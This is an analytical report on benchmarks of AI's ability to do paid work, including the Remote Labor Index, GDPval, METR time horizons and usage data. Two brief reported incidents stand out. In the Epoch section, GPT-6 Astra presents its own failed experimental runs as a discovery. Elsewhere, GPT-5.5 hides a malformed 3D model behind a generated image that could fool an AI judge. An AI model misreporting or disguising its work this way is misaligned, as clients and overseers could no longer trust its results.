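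The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the index with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI. Scale AI says the two organizations chose freelance work because each project comes with a clear brief, a price and a finished product. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers advertised on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and bought samples of past work for an average of $41. They added some work by people they found elsewhere online.

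The final set, after checking and cleaning, had 240 projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The professionals reported that the projects took over 6,000 hours in total and were worth more than $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few long ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features from photographs, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments.

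The index leaves out a lot of remote work. The researchers excluded projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs done in a team, such as project management. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that graders couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. The last rule removed back-end development, the part of programming that users never see. Because AI is unusually good at programming, the rule probably lowers AI's score.

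#### How graders decide

An AI agent receives the brief and the client's files, works without further help and hands in its result. A grader then compares it with the professional's version, taking the position of a "reasonable client", and gives one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is so much worse that a client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a client would accept it.
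3. It meets that standard and is better overall than the professional's.

Three graders judge each project and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict.

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4 percent of the time. But AI failed almost every project then, and two graders who each passed a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree 95 percent of the time. A new measurement would be more informative now that AI passes a fifth of the projects. The researchers expected agreement to fall as AI's work became more complex. Graders spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, which seems short for work that took a professional several days.

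The standard is stricter than whether anyone would buy the work. A café owner might accept a plain logo for $5, even if a $200 one is better. Human professionals wouldn't score 100 percent either. The freelancers probably sold the researchers work they were proud of, so another professional given the same brief would sometimes fall short. A trial with a second group of freelancers would show how often.

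#### From 6 projects to 51

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| By October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |

The last column is the automation rate multiplied by 240. The first agents mostly failed in basic ways. Graders found poor quality in 46 percent of the work and missing parts in 36 percent, including a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The agents succeeded mainly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing, and code for interactive charts. Manus passed 2.5 percent of the projects, but those projects made up 1.2 percent of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991), so they were cheaper than average.

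Early reports of the July results, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1 percent, while Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that graders had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, so 16.1 percent corresponds to 35 passes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6 percent. The revised score matches 38 passes out of 240, so the graders probably assessed the rest later and passed three of them. That is about as many as one would expect, since 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty.

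The correction matters much less than the sample size. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, 38 passes would be consistent with a true rate between about 11 and 20 percent. In the latest scores from Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, Opus 5.5 is at 21.25 percent, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 and Fable 5.1 at 17.92. Opus 5.5 is therefore ahead of Astra by one project, a difference too small to suggest that it is better at freelance work.

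#### New models and new software

Better models account for only part of the rise since October 2025. An AI agent consists of a model and the software that gives it tools and sets how long it can work, and the researchers changed that software a great deal between rounds.

At launch, agents had one hour per project, a budget of $30 and few of the relevant programs. By July they had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when a task needed one, and more than 30 professional applications. Their budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The researchers also added a critic, a second AI agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety says this improves results in practice, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

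Rerunning an older model with the July software would show how much of the rise came from the software, but the July round tested only three new models. Two other comparisons suggest that the models mattered a lot. Brand and Burnham report that agents already had much more time and software when Claude Opus 4.5 was tested, yet it scored only 3.75 percent. In July, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent, and Fable 5 scored almost twice that with the same software but three times the budget.

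The software is part of the system for anyone measuring what AI can do today. But it makes the trend harder to extrapolate, because the researchers can remove a one-hour limit only once.

#### What failed attempts cost

The index also reports autoflation, the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing all the projects. For each project, the calculation uses the price of the AI's work if the AI succeeds for less than the freelancer's price, and the freelancer's price otherwise. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

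Suppose a client has ten projects that freelancers would do for $200 each, and an AI that costs $50 per attempt can complete two of them. Autoflation counts two projects at $50 and eight at $200, for a total of $1,700, which is 15 percent less than the $2,000 freelancers would charge for all ten. But the client doesn't know in advance which two will succeed. Trying AI on all ten costs $500, and freelancers then charge $1,600 for the eight failures, so the client spends $2,100, 5 percent more than without AI, and also has to check ten pieces of AI work. At a success rate of 21 percent, automation saves money only if attempts are very cheap or someone can predict which ones will work.

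Checking is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate on four older agents' projects was about the same as human graders', around 3 percent. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 6.25 percent and 8.33 percent. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge can miss failures. GPT-5.5 was asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it, but it produced a malformed model and made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and AI still struggles to operate the software needed to do that.

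### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers far more occupations. It includes 44 whose work is largely digital, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quotation from a price list, following international standards that have to be looked up. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

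Experts from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro had the best result in February 2026, winning 60 percent of comparisons, tying 14 percent and losing 26 percent.

The usual headline figure adds wins and ties, which gives 74 percent. This is the share of comparisons in which experts rated the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, not the share of the work that AI can do. If AI and the professionals were equally good and tied 14 percent of the time, each would win 43 percent, and the headline figure would be 57 percent. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that, because experts preferred its work more than twice as often as the professional's. But these preferences don't measure how bad the losing work was. A firm that sends out 100 quotations will care a great deal if two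 of them contain the wrong price, even if customers like the layout of the other 98.

GDPval has some smaller flaws. Brand and Burnham found that about 5 percent of the public tasks require a forecast for a period that is now over, such as the energy market in the first half of 2025, so AI with web access can look up what happened. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of GDP. They argue that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields, and their own test covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity but omits government and real estate. That makes sense for comparing the most advanced models, but it would be a mistake for forecasting employment, since many people work in government and real estate. GDPval isn't weighted by employment either, because it has 30 tasks for every occupation, however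 many people work in it.

### APEX-Agents

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and test AI, built APEX-Agents around three well-paid jobs: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. The instructions are complete, but the AI also gets a folder of files that includes duplicates, half-finished work and documents about other clients. In one task, it has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains other countries' privacy laws.

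About 90 percent of the tasks require a written answer, which an AI model checks against a list of facts. This is safer than having AI judge a 3D model, because the grader only has to find particular statements in a text. Opus 4.6 had the best score in February, at 30 percent. Brand and Burnham suspect that this score understates what the model can do, because the test makes AI manage 79 tools, many of them unfamiliar versions of ordinary programming tools.

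Mercor also used AI to make the tasks harder, and it's unclear how closely the harder versions resemble ordinary work. A score of 30 percent therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 30 percent of a banker's tasks.

The February scores for GDPval and APEX-Agents predate Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In March, OpenAI reported a GDPval score of about 83 percent for GPT-5.4, again counting wins and ties. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as state of the art on professional work, so the current best scores are probably higher.

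### Why the scores differ so much

It is tempting to explain February's gap between 4 and 74 percent by the length of the work, since the average freelance project took people four times as long as the average GDPval task. Brand and Burnham give that as one of their two reasons. The July results count against it. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken people, AI was no less successful at the long ones. (This is also awkward for time horizons, which assume that work gets harder for AI as it takes people longer.)

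Their other reason, that AI is weaker at visual and audio work than at text, explains more. GDPval consists mostly of documents and spreadsheets, whereas freelance projects often require the AI to operate design software and check the images it produces for errors, such as a house whose roof differs between two pictures. On Scale Labs' site, Fable 5.1 scores 99.1 percent on a software engineering test and 17.9 percent on the freelance projects.

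Results differ between tests of office work partly because the tests set different pass marks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports two results for each model on 122 professional tasks. Opus 5.5 passes 43.4 percent of the tasks but scores 71.6 percent, apparently because the score includes partial credit. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives AI 50 tax assignments and requires the work to satisfy 95 percent of a rubric to pass.

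| Test | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, score | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| Agents' Last Exam, tasks passed | 43.4% | 42.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| DAYJOB, tax | 9.2% | 4.8% |

All eight figures describe the same two models in autumn 2026. A writer could accurately cite one row to make AI look ready to replace accountants, or another to make it look incapable of doing their work.

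### Self-contained tasks and whole jobs

Brand and Burnham mainly argue that even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval or APEX-Agents wouldn't show that AI had automated a profession. In all three, the AI receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. The instructions never change partway through, and the AI has no company policies to remember or colleagues to consult. They expect AI that scores highly to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

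A test made up of self-contained tasks can cover at most 28 hours of the bookkeeper's 40-hour week, or 70 percent of the job. The other 12 hours go to explaining the accounts to the owner, pressing customers for late payments and answering an auditor's questions, all of which depend on how another person responds.

Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the work they excluded. But they argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work, without having trained for the test, would probably have general skills that carried over to new jobs. That is plausible and a good reason to take a very high score seriously, but it leaves open how much of the excluded work such an AI could do. Researchers can test that separately. Scale Labs tests whether agents notice missing information and ask the right questions. GPT-6 Astra scores 65 out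 of 100 on this test, and the best model scores 80.

Epoch AI has also tested AI models on its own staff's work, with the context and tools that employees use. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) found that the top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards Epoch applies to employees. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported that those newer models didn't meet Epoch's standard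 either.

Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and the selection makes AI look slightly worse than it is. Epoch removed a task that involved making a simple chart because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right at the first attempt. Staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If researchers keep removing tasks once AI can do them, the score could stay at 65 percent while AI takes over more of the job.

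The Remote Labor Index doesn't have that problem, because its projects stay the same from round to round. The researchers keep 230 of them private so that AI developers can't train on them, but this also means outsiders can't inspect them. A rise from 6 projects to 51 in a year is good evidence that AI can finish much more work by itself than before, though neither figure is a share of anybody's job.

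### What a score would prove about replacement

The three tests bear in different ways on definitions based on replacement.

| Test | What a score near 100 percent would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | AI can finish self-contained creative and technical projects as well as a freelancer | Work with clients or teams, and most of Upwork's categories |
| GDPval | AI's documents are at least as good as an experienced professional's in 44 occupations | Whether an employer could use them unchecked, and the rest of each job |
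| APEX-Agents | AI can find the relevant facts among messy files in three professions | Whether a client would accept the finished work, and every other profession |

Low scores can be more conclusive than high ones. An AI that fails four-fifths of ordinary freelance projects clearly isn't high-level machine intelligence, which covers *every* task. But it might still outperform people at *most* economically valuable work, because animators and product designers are a small part of the workforce. A low score might also mean that the software limited the model's performance, as it may have done at launch.

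Averages also cause a problem for definitions that count roles, such as the threshold of 90 percent of 2025's roles. An average of 74 percent on GDPval could mean that AI matches professionals on 74 percent of the tasks in each of the 44 occupations, and so can't completely take over any of them. It could also mean that AI matches them on nearly 99 percent of the tasks in 33 occupations and on none in the other 11. A forecaster using such a definition needs a score for each occupation and a rule for how high it must be for the role to count.

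Cost can also affect whether an AI meets a definition. Fable 5's budget of up to $150 is most of the price of the median freelance project. That would be acceptable under the LEAP panel's definition, which lets AI cost five times as much as people, but it would fail Karnofsky's definition on any project for which a freelancer charges much less than $150.

GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games left open whether it can match people at most economically useful cognitive work. The tests on paid work suggest that it can't if it has to finish the work by itself. Astra passed 21 percent of the freelance projects and 5 percent of the tax assignments, and it produced nothing that Epoch would have accepted without changes. If the definition lets a person check and correct the work, GDPval suggests that Astra can, since experts already preferred an older model's documents to those of experienced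 professionals.

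## Measuring the length of task AI can finish

A pass rate depends on which projects are in the test, and it doesn't show how large a piece of work AI can finish. The evaluation group METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. A two-hour horizon is easier to picture than a 43 percent score, but it is easy to misread.

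### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
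3. METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is a straight line when success is expressed as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds are 0 at a 50 percent success rate and about 1.39 at 80 percent. METR's original estimate for GPT-5 was a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. A curve through those two points is:

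log-odds = 1.88 × log10(137 ÷ task length in minutes)

It gives GPT-5 a 66 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26 percent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

GPT-5 completed some tasks well beyond its time horizon and failed at others well below it, so the horizon isn't the longest task that a model can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* at one point describes it that way. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also isn't the time that the AI spends working, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed.

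### From four minutes to a working week

The table gives 50 percent horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | Horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
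| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR's revised estimate of GPT-5's time horizon is over an hour longer than the original, although the model hadn't changed. Between the two estimates, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others, bringing the total to 228.

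The error range for Opus 4.6 is very wide because the model could do most of the tasks, and few are long enough to show where it starts to fail. Only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated the length of the rest. METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

The 80 percent horizon is much shorter. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 1 hour 3 minutes, compared with 14.5 hours for the 50 percent horizon. An employer who needs four attempts in five to succeed would give Opus 4.6 tasks that take about an hour, rather than two working days.

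METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, states that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures fit the earlier ones, since a horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. But a 40-hour week also falls inside the error range for Opus 4.6, so the two estimates alone are weak evidence of how fast AI improved in between.

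In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. She extrapolated from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, using the doubling time since 2019. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative.

The doubling time depends on which years the trend covers. The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would take at each rate to grow 50-fold, from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year.

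| Trend | Doubling time | From a week to a year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.0 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.0 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.4 years |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 1.7 years |

Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every human timing were double its true value, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings were systematically off by as much as individual people's times differ. Accounting for people's failed attempts made the horizons 28 to 47 percent longer.

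An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

The logistic curve also assumes that each tenfold increase in length makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the faster growth since 2023 may come from METR's choice of tasks.

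### What a week-long horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear tests of success, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other domains, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth in these domains but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

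Even within software, METR's task times differ from the time an employee would take. The people METR times have about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task without any background, like a new hire or a freelancer. A bookkeeper who knows a client might find the cause of a wrong balance in two hours, while a temporary replacement would need six. METR would count this as a six-hour task, so an AI with a six-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing work that takes the regular bookkeeper two hours.

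Most jobs also include work that software can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's update included some of this work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI developers can train a model to code by rewarding code that passes a test, but they have no such test for whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

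*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons with data on work inside AI companies. Its OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), which measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons that Naam derived from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, which infers horizons from a general index of benchmark scores instead of using METR's own measurements. But METR's warnings about context and untidy work would lead us to expect a gap in this direction.

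These limits matter for Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which requires a model to complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks by itself. Astra has reached a time horizon of one week on self-contained software projects at a 50% success rate. A forecaster who uses the time horizon as a threshold therefore has to specify the tasks and the success rate as well as the length.

### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

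*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech, tested AI on a much wider range of work. It examined whether AI masters tasks of one length after another, like a series of crashing waves, or improves at tasks of every length at once, like a rising tide.

The researchers started from O*NET's tasks and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model could save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, about 150 words long and with all the necessary information. The results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. For each example, five models from a set of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 each wrote an answer of up to 700 words.

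People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers without being told that AI had written them. They estimated how long each task would take a person and rated each answer from 1 to 9, as a manager would. An answer rated 1 to 3 needs substantial or complete rework, and one rated 4 to 6 is useful after editing. A 7 is usable as it stands, an 8 is as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 is better than an average worker's.

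Across 60,845 ratings, 60 percent of answers scored 7 or more, 49.7 percent scored 8 or more, and 27 percent scored 9. Success at the 7 mark ranged from 49.8 percent in legal occupations to 69 percent in installation, maintenance and repair. The fitted curve for that mark is:

log-odds = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(minutes)

For a one-hour task, log10(60) is 1.78, so the log-odds are 1.02 − 0.48 = 0.54 and the success rate is 63 percent. The table compares this curve with the one for GPT-5 on METR's tasks.

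| Human time | 41 models, MIT FutureTech's tasks | GPT-5, METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 66% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 23% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 9% |

Success rates hardly fall as MIT FutureTech's tasks get longer. The curve of success rate against task length crosses 50 percent at about 100 hours, even though it includes models from 2023 that could do only a few minutes' work on METR's tasks. It crosses 80 percent at less than three seconds, far below the length of any task in the study. Neither figure sensibly describes what these models can do. When a curve is this flat, the horizon depends almost entirely on the chosen success rate.

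### Longer horizons without much more reliability

A flat curve also makes progress look very fast if we measure it by horizons. Mertens and colleagues fitted another curve to the best models of each period and included their release dates:

log-odds = 0.438 + 0.411 × (years since January 2023) − 0.308 × log10(minutes)

For tasks that take people 90 minutes, this gives a success rate of 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 and 71 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Over those 15 months, the log-odds rose by 0.411 × 1.25 = 0.514. A tenfold increase in task length lowers them by 0.308, so tasks could become 10^(0.514 ÷ 0.308), or about 47, times as long before the success rate dropped back to 60 percent. The 60 percent horizon therefore rose from 90 minutes to 70 hours, which is 5.5 doublings, or one every 2.7 months.

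Meanwhile, the failure rate on 90-minute tasks fell only from 40 percent to 29. At that pace, the rate halves about every two and a half years, and the study gives a range of 2.2 to 2.8 years for tasks of different lengths. A firm that gave AI a hundred such tasks would have to redo 29 of them instead of 40, which saves some work but is far less than a 47-fold improvement.

The same gain would have lengthened the horizon much more slowly on METR's tasks. Mertens and colleagues estimate from METR's data that a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by 1.08. With that slope, a gain of 0.514 would only have tripled the horizon in 15 months, a doubling time of more than nine months.

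The two studies' doubling times therefore shouldn't be compared as measures of the speed of progress. MIT FutureTech's is shorter, at 2.7 months against METR's 131 days since 2023, but the log-odds of success rose more than twice as fast on METR's tasks. A doubling time of 131 days is 2.8 doublings a year, which with a slope of 1.08 means that log-odds on METR's tasks rose by about 0.9 a year, compared with 0.41 on MIT FutureTech's. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates for the same reason, and forecasters interested in employment should do so too.

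### Why the curves have different slopes

| | METR | MIT FutureTech |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 228, mostly in software | 6,648, from almost every kind of occupation |
| Form of the work | Working in a computer environment with tools | One written answer of up to 700 words |
| Human time | Mostly from timing people | Workers' own estimates |
| Grader | Software | Workers with experience of the occupation |
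| Change in log-odds when a task is ten times as long | −1.08 | −0.27 |

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their slope was flatter than METR's. METR's tasks include some that take seconds, but leaving out the shortest only changed METR's slope to −0.99. Workers may have estimated the times badly, but typical errors would have to be as large as 5.5-fold to flatten METR's slope to theirs. Combining many models in one curve could also hide steep curves for individual models, but nearly all of those were flat as well.

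The researchers think the kind of task is a more likely explanation. METR's tasks often have a definite answer, such as finding a subtle bug, and a single mistake can ruin a long attempt. In most office work, a mistake does less damage. But the slope for computer and mathematical occupations in the researchers' own study was −0.29, barely steeper than average, so the difference isn't simply between software and other work.

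The format probably explains some of it. A worker who estimates that a report takes ten hours may include eight hours of gathering facts that the prompt already supplies, which leaves the AI only two hours of work. This would make long tasks look easier than they are but have little effect on short ones.

Graders can also flatten the curve by making mistakes. Suppose AI really succeeds at 90 percent of short tasks and 30 percent of long ones, and graders accept 80 percent of good answers and 40 percent of bad ones. The measured success rates are then:

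- short tasks: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76 percent
- long tasks: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 52 percent

Noise has shrunk a real difference of 60 points to 24. Mertens and colleagues think such noise is unlikely to affect their results much. They excluded careless participants and had to replace about 43 percent of the data they first collected. But even a careful reader can miss an error in an answer that sounds right, whereas METR's software checks the code by running it.

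The Remote Labor Index provides independent evidence that the flat curve is partly real, since AI was no less successful at its longer projects. MIT FutureTech found no statistically significant relationship between task length and success in 11 of its 22 groups of occupations. A time horizon has little meaning for that kind of work, because longer tasks aren't measurably harder for AI.

### The projection for 2030

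Mertens and colleagues project that, if progress continues at the same pace, AI will produce usable answers on most of the study's tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030, depending on the task's length. The range is 85 to 96 percent for answers at least as good as an average worker's, and 78 to 91 percent for better ones. They call the projection an upper bound because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as quickly as they have.

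The projection extends 15 months of observed progress by more than four years. Most of the observed success rates lie between 44 and 67 percent, where many different curves would fit about equally well, but the projection depends on the curve's shape above 88 percent. The researchers tried one alternative shape and got similar results, which is reassuring, but other shapes could still give different results. The last failures may also be harder to eliminate than the earlier ones, for example if they come from tasks with ambiguous instructions.

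It is also unclear whether any worker would score 97 percent. The study graded only AI answers, so it has no success rate for people. If graders reject one good answer in ten because they would have written it differently, even a perfect AI would score only 90 percent.

The trend can be tested before 2030. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and the curve predicts that the best models at the end of 2026 will have a success rate of about 81 percent on 90-minute tasks. Testing GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks, with similar graders, would show whether progress has kept up with the trend.

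The selection of tasks limits what we could learn about jobs from even an accurate projection. GPT-4 screened O*NET's tasks and kept 62.6 percent, using a looser threshold than Eloundou and colleagues, who required a time saving of half. If AI succeeds at 93 percent of the tasks that passed and none of the others, it can do 58 percent of all tasks (0.626 × 0.93). That is still too high as a measure of automation, because many of the selected tasks are only partly text, and the study tests only the written part. For the bookkeeper's task of pressing customers for late payments, the example might be to write a reminder letter. AI could score 9 for an excellent letter, but somebody would still have to phone the customers who ignored it.

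## Recording what AI is used for at work

AI companies can measure what AI is used for at work from their records of what people ask it to do, and economists can measure it by surveying firms and workers. Both methods measure adoption rather than feasibility. A test can show that AI writes an excellent reminder letter, but not whether any bookkeeper uses it to write one. The results differ greatly, mostly because some studies count conversations, some count working hours and some count firms.

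### Matching conversations to tasks

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic samples conversations and has AI classifiers sort them, so its researchers can work with totals instead of reading what people wrote. One classifier identifies the O*NET task closest to what the user asked for. Others label the conversation as work, coursework or personal, and label how the user and Claude worked together as one of five patterns. The patterns are shown here with invented examples.

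| Pattern | What the user does | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a pile of receipts and takes the finished ledger entries | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Asks for a reminder letter, then for a firmer version | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on a budget with Claude, each changing the other's figures | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks how to record a customer's deposit | Augmentation |
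| Validation | Submits a finished payroll and asks Claude to look for mistakes | Augmentation |

Feedback loops and task iteration differ only slightly. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user contributes little or nothing beyond the request, for example when someone has Claude edit an email and then make it more casual. If the same person had rewritten a paragraph before asking for the second version, the conversation might well have counted as augmentation.

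The classifier identifies the task, not the user's job. When Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their sessions, managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Managers seem to use Claude mostly for other kinds of work. For example, a café owner who asks Claude to match till receipts to a bank statement adds to the total for bookkeepers, whether the café would otherwise have paid a bookkeeper or the owner had always done the work.

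A lot of use has nothing to do with work. Personal conversations make up around 35 percent of the total on weekdays and almost half at weekends, excluding programming tools and requests from other companies' software. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average.

### Delegation as a sign of automation

According to Anthropic, about half of chat use in the 2025 data looked like automation, as did three quarters of use through the application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. The higher API figure makes sense because no person is there to discuss the work when, for example, a program sends Claude 10,000 invoices overnight.

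The figure for chat has moved in both directions. Anthropic (2026) found in its January report that 45 percent of chats in November 2025 were automated and 52 percent augmented. Three months earlier, 49 percent had been automated and 47 percent augmented. Anthropic had changed the product in the meantime, for example by letting Claude create files and remember earlier conversations. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that augmentation had reached 53 percent by February 2026.

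PPC Land also reports that the automated share of API use fell sharply in February, and attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic's March report (2026) describes only a slight rise in augmentation in API use. Both can be right if many requests left the automated category without being counted as augmentation. A forecaster who had bet on the API figure would have won or lost for reasons unrelated to how companies use AI.

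The June report shows that the choice of product also affects the result. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but a single human prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude's autonomy is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest comes from differences in what they produce.

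The overall automated share can rise without anyone changing how they use a given product. If 45 percent of chats and 75 percent of agent sessions are automated, and agent sessions grow from 20 to 50 percent of the total, the overall share rises from 51 to 60 percent. That increase may be real, since people are delegating more, but data from chat alone would not show it.

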